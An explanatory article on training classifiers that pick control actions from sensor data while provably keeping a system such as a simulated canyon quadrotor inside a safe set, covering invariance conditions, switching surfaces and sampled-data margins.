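# Training sensor-based classifiers that provably keep a controlled system in a safe set

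## Controlling a system by classifying what its sensors see

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, usually after training on labelled examples. In feedback control, where a machine repeatedly measures and corrects its own behaviour, a classifier can choose the correction. For example, it can sort each image from a drone's camera into "trail ahead", "trail to the left" or "trail to the right", with each category corresponding to one steering command. Control engineers call this arrangement a classifier in the loop. The drone needs no map or estimate of its position, but without them it is hard to predict where it will end up. For a drone flying among trees, where it ends up matters more than how many images the classifier labels correctly.

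### The loop

The state of a system, written $x$, is the short list of numbers that determine how it moves next. For a robot in a corridor, two numbers may do: its heading and its distance from the centre line. The robot has no direct access to them. It has a measurement $y$, such as a camera image or a range scan, which may run to hundreds or thousands of numbers. A sensor map $H$ connects the two:

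$$y = H(x).$$

Nobody can write down $H$, the function from state to sensor reading, because it depends on the walls, the light and the lens. Treating the reading as a function of the state also assumes that the same state always produces the same reading. *Training Classifiers For Feedback Control With Safety In Mind* (Poonawala, Lauffer and Topcu, 2021) defends that assumption for robots whose surroundings stand still or change slowly.

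One trip round the loop goes as follows. The system is in state $x$ and the sensor delivers $y = H(x)$. The classifier, $C_Y$, assigns $y$ a label $b$ from a finite list. The label selects a control input $u_b$, say "turn left at a fixed rate". That input moves the system according to its dynamics, $\dot{x} = f(x, u_b)$, to a new state, which yields a new measurement. (A label can also stand for a small control rule that uses $y$ itself, but constant inputs are the simple case.)

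The textbook alternative puts an estimator between the sensor and the controller. It computes an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the state from $y$ and then applies a control law $u = k(\hat{x})$. An engineer can then design $k$ and prove properties of it using only the low-dimensional state. However, computing $\hat{x}$ from a camera image is difficult. A classifier avoids this problem because it only has to recognise the current situation. Poonawala and colleagues give the example of obstacle avoidance by sonar, where the robot only needs to detect that something is close.

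A proof about a controller $k(x)$ does not directly apply to a system that chooses its action from the sensor reading $y$ without computing the state $x$. But $y = H(x)$, so the composition $C_Y(H(x))$ is still a function from states to actions. Training a classifier on images therefore also implicitly divides the state space into regions, each with one action, and the proofs in this field work on those regions.

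### The forest-trail drone

A quadrotor that followed mountain trails prompted the theory. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Visual Perception of Forest Trails*, Giusti, Guzzi and colleagues (2016) trained a deep neural network to classify whole images by the trail's main direction relative to the direction of view. Earlier trail-following software had tried to outline the trail in the image from low-level cues such as contrast. The training footage came from hikes with three head-mounted cameras, one aimed straight ahead and the others 30 degrees to either side, which gave them images for three headings. The network was as accurate as people at the same task. Each class was then matched to a steering action (forward, left or right). Giusti and colleagues called their flight results preliminary.

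The three orientation labels in this design describe which way the drone points but not where it is. Smolyanskiy, Kamenev and colleagues at NVIDIA (2017), in *Toward Low-Flying Autonomous MAV Trail Navigation using Deep Neural Networks*, observed that a drone flying parallel to the trail but near its edge gets the label "straight", does not turn, and eventually hits branches. They added three labels for sideways offset. To compare designs, they flew a drone along a straight trail and forced it into two-second rotations. The drone continued on the diverted course with almost no correction under a standard three-class network, recovered slowly under their own version of the Giusti network, and recovered quickly under the six-class network. The networks differed in other ways too, but the edge-of-trail failure follows from the labels alone, because a controller cannot correct an offset that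 does not affect its labels.

### Safe sets and invariance

The **safe set** $S$ is the set of states that the system must not leave. The task determines $S$, and a system that starts in $S$ may be unable to stay there. Suppose a car is heading for a wall and $S$ contains every combination of position and speed in which the car has not yet hit the wall. At 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop. If the wall is 10 metres away, the car is in $S$ now, but no driver can keep it there.

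A set is **control invariant** if from every state in it some choice of inputs keeps the system inside. The formal definition in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) requires an admissible feedback law $u = \pi(x)$ under which no trajectory starting in the set ever leaves it. For example, if a room warms while its heater is on and cools while it is off, the temperatures from 18 to 22 °C form a control invariant set, because switching the heater off at 22 °C and on at 18 °C keeps the room in that range.

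A set is **invariant**, without the qualifier, if the controller actually installed keeps the system inside:

$$x(t_0) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in S \quad \text{for all } t > t_0.$$

In the same room, the range from 18 to 22 °C is invariant under the rule "heat below 20 °C, otherwise do not". It is not invariant under the rule "always heat", but it is still control invariant, because that only requires that some controller can keep the temperature in the range.

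When $S$ fails even the weaker test, as in the car example, the remedy is to shrink it, which for the car means removing every state whose stopping distance exceeds the gap. The largest set of states from which safety can be maintained is called the viability kernel. Computing it exactly is often difficult for complex systems, and *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) describes the more tractable approach of looking for some invariant set together with a known control law. These definitions allow the law $\pi(x)$ to treat any two states differently, but a classifier of measurements must give the same label to two states that produce the same reading.

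### The canyon vehicle

Poonawala and colleagues simplified the forest drone problem enough to prove results about it, and their version is the running example from here on. In a robot simulator, a quadrotor flies along a canyon about one metre wide at the bottom. Its laser scanner returns 200 range readings over a field of view of two radians. The state consists of the quadrotor's heading $\psi$ relative to the path through the canyon and its sideways offset $d$ from that path. The heading is zero when the quadrotor points along the path. The quadrotor has three actions.

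| Action | Command | Effect in a straight canyon |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.5 m/s | $\dot{\psi} = 0$, $\dot{d} = 0.5 \sin\psi$ |
| Turn left | +0.15 rad/s, no forward speed | $\dot{\psi} = 0.15$, $\dot{d} = 0$ |
| Turn right | −0.15 rad/s, no forward speed | $\dot{\psi} = -0.15$, $\dot{d} = 0$ |

In a bend, the path direction changes under the vehicle, so $\psi$ drifts even in straight flight. The safe set is a rectangle:

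$$S = \{(\psi, d) : |d| \le 0.5 \text{ m},\ |\psi| \le \pi/2\}.$$

From a heading of 30 degrees, the vehicle needs three and a half seconds to line up with the path, but flying forward at that heading takes it from the centre line to the edge of $S$ in two seconds. Turning on the spot does not change $d$, so in a straight canyon the vehicle can always rotate until it points inward and then fly forward, which makes $S$ control invariant. The vehicle stays in $S$ only if the classifier picks the turn in time. A rule based on heading alone, like the one the forest network learned, does not. For example, if the rule is "fly forward whenever $|\psi|$ is below 15 degrees", a vehicle at $d = 0.45$ m with a heading of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) drifts outward at 5 centimetres a second and is out of $S$ one second later.

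### Why a low test error does not make the loop safe

Classifiers are usually judged by counting their mistakes on examples held back from training. This count predicts future performance if the test examples and future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, which statisticians call the IID assumption (independent and identically distributed). Poonawala and colleagues point out that feedback control violates this assumption, because the next measurement is $H$ of the next state, which depends on the label the classifier has just assigned. *Physical AI* (2026) traces the general idea of systems whose actions affect what they later observe to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics of 1948. The forest drone, for example, was trained on images from viewpoints a hiker chose, but its viewpoints in flight depend on its own earlier decisions.

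People who train robots to copy an expert call this effect compounding error. A small mistake moves the robot to a state that the expert rarely visited, where the policy is less reliable and makes further mistakes. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for smooth, deterministic imitators, the error in execution can exceed the training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in control problems that look benign. When the task is to copy sequences of discrete tokens, the factor grows at most polynomially. The canyon vehicle has three discrete actions but a continuous state, so it fits neither case exactly and neither growth rate applies to it directly.

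One standard remedy for this mismatch is DAgger (short for data aggregation). As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the engineer runs the trained policy, asks the expert for the correct action in the states the policy reached, adds those examples to the data and trains again. This narrows the gap between training and operation, but invariance requires a guarantee for every state in $S$, which DAgger does not provide.

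Even if the test states matched the operating states perfectly, the test error would still be an average, which doesn't show where the mistakes fall. For example, a canyon classifier might be right everywhere except in one patch, with $d$ between 0.45 and 0.50 m and $\psi$ between 0.2 and 0.5 radians, where it selects "forward" instead of "turn right". The patch covers about 0.5% of the area of $S$, so the classifier scores 99.5% on test states spread evenly over $S$. Yet a vehicle that starts in the patch drifts outward at 10 centimetres a second or more and leaves $S$ within about half a second. If the same patch were in the middle of the canyon, with $d$ between −0.025 and 0.025 m, the score would still be 99.5%, but the vehicle would leave the patch in about half a second and the classifier would then turn it round well before it reached the edge of $S$.

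Smolyanskiy and colleagues measured the accuracy of five networks on trail images from the Swiss Alps. They then used each one to fly a drone along the same 250-metre trail in the Pacific Northwest and recorded the share of the time in which no human had to take over to prevent a collision.

| Network | Labels | Accuracy on images | Time without takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6 | 92% | 88% |
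| SqueezeNet | 6 | 86% | 98% |
| TrailNet (their own) | 6 | 84% | 100% |
| Reduced AlexNet | 6 | 81% | 97% |
| Network of Giusti and colleagues | 3 | 79% | 80% |

The most accurate network in the table flew worse than three less accurate ones, which rules out using image accuracy to rank controllers. This may not be a clean test of the feedback effect, because the networks differed in speed and training objective and flew only one trail, on a different continent from the one in the test images. Smolyanskiy and colleagues emphasize overconfidence. An early version turned too late because it gave its preferred class a probability of 0.9 or more. Their controller blended the probabilities into a turning angle, so it was not strictly choosing among fixed actions.

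Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, bounds how far a system's trajectory shifts when one training example is replaced. The bound combines the learned function's sensitivity to that example with a gain determined by the dynamics, which can damp or amplify the disturbance. A test-set score gives no information about that gain. Poonawala, Lauffer and Topcu (2019) had already stated in *Training Classifiers For Feedback Control* that a low training loss does not necessarily indicate how the closed loop behaves.

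### From analysis to design

This line of work began in 2017, when Poonawala and Topcu applied the mathematics of switched systems, which jump between several laws of motion, to classifiers in the loop. They used it to explain the behaviour of the forest drone, and their guarantees were qualitative. In 2019, they and Lauffer added stability conditions to the training problem, but this restricted the classifier to linear boundaries between measurements. The 2021 paper instead addressed invariance of a given set, in two steps. The first step designs a state classifier $C_X$ that provably keeps the modelled system in $S$, and the second trains a measurement classifier $C_Y$, of any type, to reproduce the labels of $C_X$ from sensor data. Others have since studied how few distinct commands a controller needs. In *Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization* (2026), a simulated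 quadrotor with twelve state variables stayed in its set in every sampled run with a codebook of only 14 entries.

Builders of such systems usually have only labeled sensor readings, but the proof for the two-step design also requires a model of how each action changes the state, and readings taken at known states. Given these and a safe set $S$, the problem is to train $C_Y$ so that no trajectory starting in $S$ ever leaves it, and to determine how far its real switching boundaries can deviate from the designed ones before the proof fails.

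## Conditions under which a set is invariant

To establish that a safe set is invariant, one can examine the velocities at its boundary. Simulating every starting state is impossible because the set contains infinitely many. The state moves continuously, so it can leave the set only through a boundary point. If no boundary point has an outward velocity, the state seems unable to leave. Mitio Nagumo turned this idea into theorems in 1942. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) is an English version of his German paper for engineers who now use it to design safety-critical controllers.

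### Nagumo's condition

Let $S$ be a closed set, meaning one that includes its boundary, and let the system obey $\dot{x} = f(x)$. At a boundary point $x$, some velocities point out of $S$ and others do not. The ones that do not form the tangent cone:

$$T_S(x) = \Big\{ v : \liminf_{h \to 0^+} \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x + hv,\, S)}{h} = 0 \Big\}.$$

In words, a short step of length $h$ along $v$ ends either in $S$ or outside it by a distance that is negligible compared with $h$. Along a straight edge the cone contains every inward velocity and the velocities along the edge itself. At the corner of a rectangle it is a quarter-plane. Nagumo's condition is

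$$f(x) \in T_S(x) \quad \text{for every boundary point } x \text{ of } S.$$

For continuous $f$, Nagumo proved that the condition holds exactly when every starting point in $S$ has at least one solution that stays in $S$. That is weaker than invariance, because an equation can have several solutions from the same starting point. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019), in *Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions*, give an example with $S = \{x_2 \le 0\}$ and

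$$\dot{x}_1 = 1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = \sqrt{|x_2|}.$$

On the boundary, where $x_2 = 0$, the velocity is $(1, 0)$, which is tangent to the boundary, so the condition holds. One solution starting at the origin stays on the boundary forever. But $x_2(t) = t^2/4$ also solves the equation, because its derivative $t/2$ equals $\sqrt{t^2/4}$, and this solution leaves $S$ immediately.

The square root causes the trouble, because it is infinitely steep at zero. A Lipschitz vector field cannot be that steep: for some constant $K$, the velocities at two states $x$ and $x^*$ differ by at most $K|x - x^*|$. Suppose a trajectory of such a field is a distance $\delta$ outside $S$, and let $x^*$ be the nearest point of $S$. The velocity at $x^*$ does not point out of $S$, and the velocity at $x$ differs from it by at most $K\delta$. The distance therefore grows no faster than

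$$\dot{\delta} \le K\delta.$$

A trajectory that starts in $S$ has $\delta = 0$ initially, and a quantity that starts at zero and grows at a rate at most proportional to its size stays at zero. Checking velocities on the boundary is therefore enough to prove invariance for a Lipschitz field.

Researchers still apply the condition directly to robots that act on camera images. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) builds a set of robot-arm poses from which the camera sees the target and the view is similar to those the policy was trained on. The paper assumes that the arm can move in any direction, so some velocity points into the set at every boundary point, and a recovery controller supplies it. In 60 simulated runs with a distracting object in the scene, adding the recovery controller raised one policy's task completion rate from 48% to 80%, but this rate doesn't measure whether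 the arm stayed in the set. The canyon vehicle is more restricted because it has only three velocities to choose from in any state.

### Level sets and corners

Tangent cones are awkward to compute, so engineers usually describe $S$ by a function $V$ whose value is at most 1 inside the set and more than 1 outside:

$$S = \{x : V(x) \le 1\}.$$

If $V$ is smooth, its gradient $\nabla V$ points in the direction of steepest increase, and Nagumo's condition becomes

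$$\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) \le 0 \quad \text{wherever } V(x) = 1.$$

The gradient must not vanish on the boundary. For example, the function $V(x) = 1 + (x-1)^3$ describes the set $x \le 1$, but its gradient at $x = 1$ is zero. The inequality then holds even for $\dot{x} = 1$, which moves the state out of the set.

For the canyon vehicle's rectangle, a suitable function is

$$V(\psi, d) = \max\left\{\frac{|\psi|}{\pi/2},\ \frac{|d|}{0.5}\right\}.$$

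Poonawala and colleagues write functions like this as $V(x) = p_i \cdot x$, with one vector $p_i$ for each edge. For the rectangle, these vectors are $(\pm 2/\pi, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 2)$, and the same form works for any convex polygon with the origin inside it. The gradient is constant along each edge, so the condition is a linear inequality in the velocity and can be used as a constraint when training a classifier.

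At a corner, $V$ has a crease and no gradient. The replacement is the generalized gradient $\partial V(x)$, the set of all weighted averages of the gradients found around the point. At the corner $(\psi, d) = (\pi/2, 0.5)$ it is

$$\partial V = \big\{\lambda\,(2/\pi,\, 0) + (1-\lambda)\,(0,\, 2) : 0 \le \lambda \le 1\big\}.$$

It is safe to require $\zeta \cdot f(x) \le 0$ for every $\zeta$ in this set. Since $\zeta \cdot f(x)$ is linear in $\lambda$, it is enough to check the two endpoints. At this corner, the endpoint conditions are $\dot{\psi} \le 0$ and $\dot{d} \le 0$, so the velocity may not point outward across either of the edges that meet there.

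### Switching surfaces

A classifier in the control loop violates the Lipschitz assumption because the action changes at the boundary between two of its regions, which makes the velocity jump. Two states very close together on opposite sides of the boundary can therefore have quite different velocities. Poonawala and colleagues call such a boundary a switching surface.

With jumps, it is not even clear what a solution is. Cortés (2009), in *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, considers a state on a line that moves left at speed 1 when $x > 0$ and right at speed 1 when $x \le 0$. From $x = 0$ it should move right, but as soon as it does, it should move left. No curve with a continuous velocity obeys this rule. The usual remedy comes from the mathematician A. F. Filippov. On a surface between regions with velocities $v_1$ and $v_2$, it permits any weighted average of the two:

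$$\dot{x} \in F(x) = \{\lambda v_1 + (1 - \lambda) v_2 : 0 \le \lambda \le 1\}.$$

This set is the convex hull of the neighbouring velocities, so where several regions meet, it contains every weighted average of their velocities. In the example, the hull at $x = 0$ is the interval from −1 to 1, which includes 0, so the state stays at zero after reaching it. Cortés also describes a brick sliding down a ramp with strong friction. Real bricks come to rest, and Filippov's solutions reproduce this, but no ordinary solution of the equation does.

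If both velocities point to the same side of the surface, the state crosses it. If both point towards the surface, the state slides along it at the weighted average of the two velocities that is tangent to the surface. During sliding, the controller switches very rapidly between two actions. If both velocities point away from the surface, a state that starts on it can go either way. For example, under $\dot{x} = \mathrm{sign}(x)$, a state at zero may move left, move right or stay at zero.

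A proof of invariance has to cover all these solutions, so the boundary condition must hold for every velocity in the hull:

$$\zeta \cdot v \le 0 \quad \text{for all } v \in F(x),\ \zeta \in \partial V(x), \text{ wherever } V(x) = 1.$$

Checking only the velocity that the controller assigns at the boundary is not enough to show that a set is invariant. Suppose $S$ is the half-line $x \le 0$, and the state stands still in $S$ but moves right at speed 1 when $x > 0$. The velocity assigned at the boundary is zero, which passes the check, but the hull there contains every velocity from 0 to 1, and a solution can leave $S$.

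The hull contains infinitely many velocities, but because the inequality is linear, it is enough to test the velocity of each neighbouring action against each neighbouring edge. At a corner, every one of these combinations matters. *Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortes, 2024) constructs a system that leaves its safe set because the controller checks too few of them. The safe set is a wedge, $x_1 + |x_2| \le 1$, with its point at $(1, 0)$. The controller chooses a number $u$, which gives the velocity $(1 - 2u,\, u)$ below the horizontal axis and $(1 - 2u,\, -u)$ above it. In each half of the wedge, the controller considers only the edge on that side, and near the point it selects $u = 1/3$.

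The velocity just below the axis is then $(1/3,\, 1/3)$, parallel to the lower edge. Just above the axis it is $(1/3,\, -1/3)$, parallel to the upper edge. Each satisfies the condition for its own edge, but their average is $(1/3,\, 0)$, so the state slides along the axis and out through the point of the wedge. Testing both velocities against both edges reveals the failure, because $(1/3,\, 1/3)$ points out of the wedge through the upper edge. With $u = 1$ the velocities become $(-1,\, 1)$ and $(-1,\, -1)$, which pass all four tests. Alyaseen and colleagues prove that the original controller is safe wherever the boundary is smooth, even though the dynamics are discontinuous, and can fail only at such corners.

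### When a tangent velocity is not enough

For a Lipschitz field, a velocity that runs exactly along the boundary is acceptable. With switching it may not be, even if the whole hull passes the test. Take $S = \{x_2 \le 0\}$ again, with the velocity

$$\dot{x} = \begin{cases} (1,\ x_1) & \text{if } x_2 > x_1^2/4, \\ (1,\ 0) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The switching surface is a parabola that touches $S$ only at the origin. At every boundary point of $S$, including the origin, the hull contains only the tangent velocity $(1, 0)$. The system can still leave $S$, because the curve $x_1 = t$, $x_2 = t^2/2$ starts at the origin, lies above the parabola and satisfies the equation. Nagumo's argument fails here even though each of the two velocity fields is Lipschitz near the origin. The argument relies on comparing a state outside $S$ with the nearest boundary point, and here those two points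 lie in different regions with different velocity fields.

One remedy is to require the inequality in a thin layer just outside $S$ as well. Maghenem and Sanfelice prove invariance from the condition

$$\nabla V(x) \cdot v \le 0 \quad \text{for all } v \in F(x), \text{ whenever } 1 < V(x) < 1 + \varepsilon,$$

which they state separately for each edge of a set with corners. To leave $S$, a trajectory would have to spend some time in this layer while $V$ rose above 1, and the condition forbids $V$ to rise there. The argument compares no neighbouring velocities, so jumps do not affect it.

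The other remedy is to make the inequality on the boundary strict, with $\zeta \cdot v < 0$ for every velocity $v$ in the hull. Near a boundary point, the hulls contain only velocities close to those in the hull at that point. The strict inequality therefore still holds just outside $S$, which implies the layer condition. Nagumo had already shown that the strict inequality makes the Lipschitz assumption unnecessary for continuous fields.

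The main theorem of Poonawala and colleagues imposes only the non-strict inequality, and only on the boundary. The parabola example cannot arise in their setting, because their switching surfaces are flat, their set is a polygon and the velocities in each region are affine functions of the state (linear plus a constant). Near a boundary point, each state just outside $S$ therefore has a boundary point in its own region that is at most a fixed multiple of the state's distance from $S$ away, so the Lipschitz argument works region by region. In the parabola example, the ratio of these two distances grows without limit near the origin.

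### The canyon vehicle, edge by edge

The canyon vehicle's safe set has four edges, so checking a classifier's behaviour on the boundary takes only a few lines. The classifier checked here is fitted only to data, with no invariance condition. Poonawala and colleagues imitated the hikers' three cameras by labelling three headings on the centre line as "turn right" at $\psi = \pi/6$, "forward" at $\psi = 0$ and "turn left" at $\psi = -\pi/6$. Their training method places each switching surface as far as possible from the examples on either side, so the action changes at $\psi = \pm\pi/12$, or ±15 degrees. All the examples have $d = 0$, so nothing in the data makes the action depend on $d$, and the result is the heading-only rule from the earlier example.

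| Edge of $S$ | Condition | Actions that satisfy it in a straight canyon | Data-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 0.5$ | $\dot{d} \le 0$ | Either turn; forward if $\psi \le 0$ | Fails for $0 < \psi \le \pi/12$ |
| $d = -0.5$ | $\dot{d} \ge 0$ | Either turn; forward if $\psi \ge 0$ | Fails for $-\pi/12 \le \psi < 0$ |
| $\psi = \pi/2$ | $\dot{\psi} \le 0$ | Forward; turn right | Passes (turns right) |
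| $\psi = -\pi/2$ | $\dot{\psi} \ge 0$ | Forward; turn left | Passes (turns left) |

At $d = 0.5$ with a heading between 0 and 15 degrees, the classifier still selects "forward", and the vehicle leaves $S$ at up to

$$0.5 \sin(\pi/12) \approx 0.13 \text{ m/s}.$$

The failing stretch is only a twelfth of that edge, but the closed loop steers the vehicle towards it. A vehicle that starts with a heading of 60 degrees turns right until it reaches 15 degrees, where the classifier switches to "forward". In a straight canyon, flying forward leaves the heading unchanged. Of the headings at which the vehicle flies forward, 15 degrees carries it outward fastest, and from the centre line it leaves $S$ in just under four seconds. A vehicle with a smaller positive heading takes longer to leave, and one with a negative heading leaves on the other side. In a straight canyon, only a vehicle that starts with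 a heading of exactly zero stays in $S$.

The same classifier can produce sliding in a bend. Suppose the path curves with a radius of 5 metres, so that $\psi$ increases at about 0.1 rad/s during forward flight. At $\psi = \pi/12$, flying forward increases the heading and turning right decreases it, so the heading stays at 15 degrees. The tangent average, about 61% forward flight and 39% turning, moves the vehicle outward at about 8 centimetres a second, which neither action does alone. When Poonawala and colleagues flew the data-only classifier in their simulated canyon, which was straight, it left $S$ as the theory predicts.

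A classifier that passes must stop the vehicle from flying forward at $d = 0.5$ whenever $\psi$ is positive. The vehicle must then turn on the spot, which gives $\dot{d} = 0$, so the strict inequality cannot hold on this part of the edge. The layer condition can be used if the classifier keeps the vehicle turning when $d$ is slightly above 0.5, because then $V$ does not rise there. Alyaseen and colleagues use a more demanding condition, which requires the controller to push the state back towards $S$ from outside the set. A vehicle turning on the spot does not meet it.

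### Decisions at intervals

So far the controller could change its action the moment the state reached a surface. A real classifier processes one image at a time and holds its chosen action until the next result. Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Preserving Control Synthesis for Sampled Data Systems*, point out that a policy that restricts the action only on the boundary cannot be implemented because it requires knowing the state at every instant. For example, a classifier might satisfy the boundary condition but select "forward" at $d = 0.49$ m with a heading of 60 degrees. If it makes one decision every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle reaches $d = 0.533$ m before the classifier can change the action.

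A discrete-time model treats the motion as a series of jumps, $x_{k+1} = G(x_k)$. The set $S$ is then invariant if $G(x)$ lies in $S$ for every $x$ in $S$. The test covers interior states as well as the boundary, because a jump can start well inside $S$ and end outside. But it ignores where the system goes between jumps. A sampled-data model keeps the continuous motion and holds the action fixed for a period $T$. If $\phi_t^b(x)$ is the state reached from $x$ after time $t$ under action $b$, the condition becomes

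$$\phi_t^{\,b}(x) \in S \quad \text{for all } 0 \le t \le T, \text{ with } b = C_X(x), \text{ for every } x \in S.$$

If the condition holds for every $x$ in $S$, the next decision also starts in $S$, and so does every later one. Sliding cannot occur in this model because the vehicle follows one action at a time, though it may switch between two actions at every decision. In a straight canyon, each action moves the state $(\psi, d)$ along a straight line and $S$ is convex, so the discrete-time test gives the same answer as the sampled-data test. In a bend, or for a vehicle with momentum, the state can leave $S$ and return between two decisions.

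Computing $\phi_t^b$ exactly is often impractical, and Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive conditions that use only the velocity at the moment of decision. They describe the safe set by $h(x) \le 0$. In continuous time a standard condition is $\dot{h} \le \alpha(-h)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, so the state may approach the boundary but must slow down as it gets closer. Their sampled version subtracts a safety margin from the right-hand side:

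$$\dot{h}(x_k, u_k) \le \alpha(-h(x_k)) - L\,T\,M.$$

Here $M$ is the maximum speed of the state, and $L$ bounds how quickly the terms of the inequality change as the state moves. In the time $T$ between decisions, the state travels at most $TM$, so the terms change by at most $LTM$. If the inequality holds with a margin of $LTM$ at one decision, it therefore continues to hold until the next.

For the upper edge of the canyon, $h = d - 0.5$. With $\alpha(r) = kr$, and with metres and radians treated alike, the speed limit is $M = 0.5$ and $L = 0.5 + k$. At $T = 0.1$ s the right-hand side reaches zero at a distance of

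$$0.05 + \frac{0.025}{k} \text{ metres}$$

from the edge. Any closer, and the condition demands motion away from the edge. Breeden and colleagues call the corresponding quantity the physical margin, and they describe it as an effective shrinkage of the safe set. With $k = 1$ it is 7.5 centimetres, and no choice of $k$ brings it down to 5.

Another of their conditions is less wasteful because it bounds the acceleration of $h$ by a number $\eta$:

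$$\dot{h}(x_k, u_k) \le -\frac{\gamma}{T}\,h(x_k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,T\,\eta, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

They prove that the term subtracted here is at most half as large as $LTM$. In simulations of a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft changing its orientation, their new conditions allowed the systems to finish tasks that an older condition blocked. For the canyon vehicle, holding one action in a straight canyon gives $\eta = 0$. With $\gamma = 1$, forward flight is then permissible exactly when

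$$d + 0.05 \sin\psi \le 0.5,$$

and this is also what the exact calculation gives. At a heading of 15 degrees the vehicle must stop flying forward 1.3 centimetres before the edge, and only at 90 degrees does it need the full 5.

A cruder rule is easier to impose. The vehicle moves at most 0.05 metres in 0.1 seconds, so the classifier can treat the strip $0.45 \le d \le 0.5$ as the boundary and never choose forward flight there when the heading is positive. The rule must hold throughout the strip because a vehicle entering from the interior can be anywhere in the strip at its next decision. The opposite edge needs a matching strip, and the heading limits need strips 0.015 radians wide, the angle the vehicle turns in one period. In the remaining 89% of $S$, any of the three actions is safe until the next decision. Mitchell and colleagues call such a region the free control set, and the rest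 of the safe set the mandatory control set.

Engineers can also keep the condition unchanged and accept a small violation. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, small sampling errors leave a slightly expanded set invariant, and that more frequent sampling keeps those errors small. But in the canyon, a set larger than $|d| \le 0.5$ would extend into the walls, so engineers have to shrink the set instead.

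Processing time adds to the sampling period. If the classifier needs 0.1 seconds to label an image and delivers one label every 0.1 seconds, an action can still be in force 0.2 seconds after the image it was based on. The strip at each side must then be 0.10 metres wide, a fifth of the distance from the centre line to the edge. The heading may also change by 0.015 radians before the new action begins, so the vehicle should fly forward in the strip only if it points inward by at least that much. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) likewise redefines the invariant set for a backup controller that holds each input between updates. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) extends the method of bounding the change between samples to groups of agents, some of them hostile.

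## How the state space is divided among the actions

When a controller chooses an action every $T$ seconds, the current state and the chosen action determine whether the system stays in $S$ until the next decision. An engineer can therefore work out, for each action, the states from which it keeps the system in $S$ for one period. The regions for different actions usually overlap, and the size of the overlaps determines how much sensing error a classifier can tolerate.

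### The exact criterion

For each action $b$, let $S_b$ be the set of states in $S$ from which $b$ keeps the system in $S$ until the next decision:

$$S_b = \{x \in S : \phi_t^{\,b}(x) \in S \ \text{ for all } 0 \le t \le T\}.$$

In a discrete-time model, where $b$ moves the state from $x$ to $G_b(x)$, the condition is simply $G_b(x) \in S$. The **allowed actions** in a state $x$, written $A(x)$, are the actions $b$ for which $x$ lies in $S_b$. They give an exact test:

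$$S \text{ is invariant} \iff C_X(x) \in A(x) \ \text{ for every } x \in S.$$

If the classifier always picks an allowed action, it meets the sampled-data condition given earlier, so the system is in $S$ at every decision and never leaves. Conversely, if the classifier picks an action that is not allowed in some state $x$ of $S$, the trajectory starting at $x$ leaves $S$ before the next decision, so $S$ is not invariant. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) contains a similar if-and-only-if lemma for transition systems, models that move between states in discrete steps.

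Unlike the boundary conditions for continuous switching, this test needs no assumptions about corners or the shape of the switching surfaces, but it requires a model accurate enough to compute $S_b$.

Where several sets $S_b$ overlap, the classifier can choose any of the corresponding actions and the system will still be in $S$ at the next decision. A switching surface can therefore lie anywhere inside the overlap of the two sets it separates. Outside the overlaps only one action is allowed, and choosing any other takes the system out of $S$.

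For the canyon vehicle, with a straight canyon and $T = 0.1$ s, the three sets are:

| Action | Where it is allowed | Share of $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | $\lvert d + 0.05\sin\psi\rvert \le 0.5$ | 96.8% |
| Turn left | $\psi \le \pi/2 - 0.015$ | 99.5% |
| Turn right | $\psi \ge -\pi/2 + 0.015$ | 99.5% |

All three actions are allowed in about 96% of $S$, where a classifier could choose among them at random without endangering the vehicle. With the cruder strips along the edges, the figure was 89%. The sets for the two turns cover $S$ on their own, so a classifier that only turns the vehicle left and right on the spot can be safe, since invariance does not require progress along the canyon.

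The criterion also gives a better way to score a classifier, by whether it picks an allowed action. The 99.5% accurate canyon classifier wrongly selected "forward" in a patch near the edge, but that action is forbidden in only about a third of the patch, so the classifier picks an allowed action in 99.84% of $S$. It is still unsafe, because every vehicle that starts in the patch drifts into the forbidden third.

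### One state variable and two actions

The trade-off between actions and sensing error is easiest to see in a system with a single state variable. The example and its formulas are an original calculation, not a published result. Let

$$x^+ = a x + u, \qquad S = [-1, 1], \qquad 1 < a \le 2,$$

where $x^+$ is the state at the next decision and the controller can choose only $u = c$ or $u = -c$. The state could be a scaled deviation from a target, which grows by the factor $a$ in each period if nobody corrects it.

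The action $-c$ is allowed when $-1 \le ax - c \le 1$, which means

$$\frac{c-1}{a} \le x \le \frac{c+1}{a}.$$

The set for $+c$ is the mirror image. The two sets cover $S$ under two conditions. At $x = 1$, the push $-c$ must be strong enough to keep the state from growing past 1, so $c \ge a - 1$. In the middle, the sets must meet, so $c \le 1$. The sets then overlap where $|x| \le (1-c)/a$, and the overlap is widest for the weakest push that still works, $c = a - 1$:

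$$|x| \le \frac{2-a}{a}.$$

Now suppose the sensor delivers $y = x + e$ with an unknown error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the controller picks $-c$ when $y \ge 0$ and $+c$ otherwise. It can push the wrong way only when $|x| \le \varepsilon$, and this does no harm as long as

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2-a}{a}.$$

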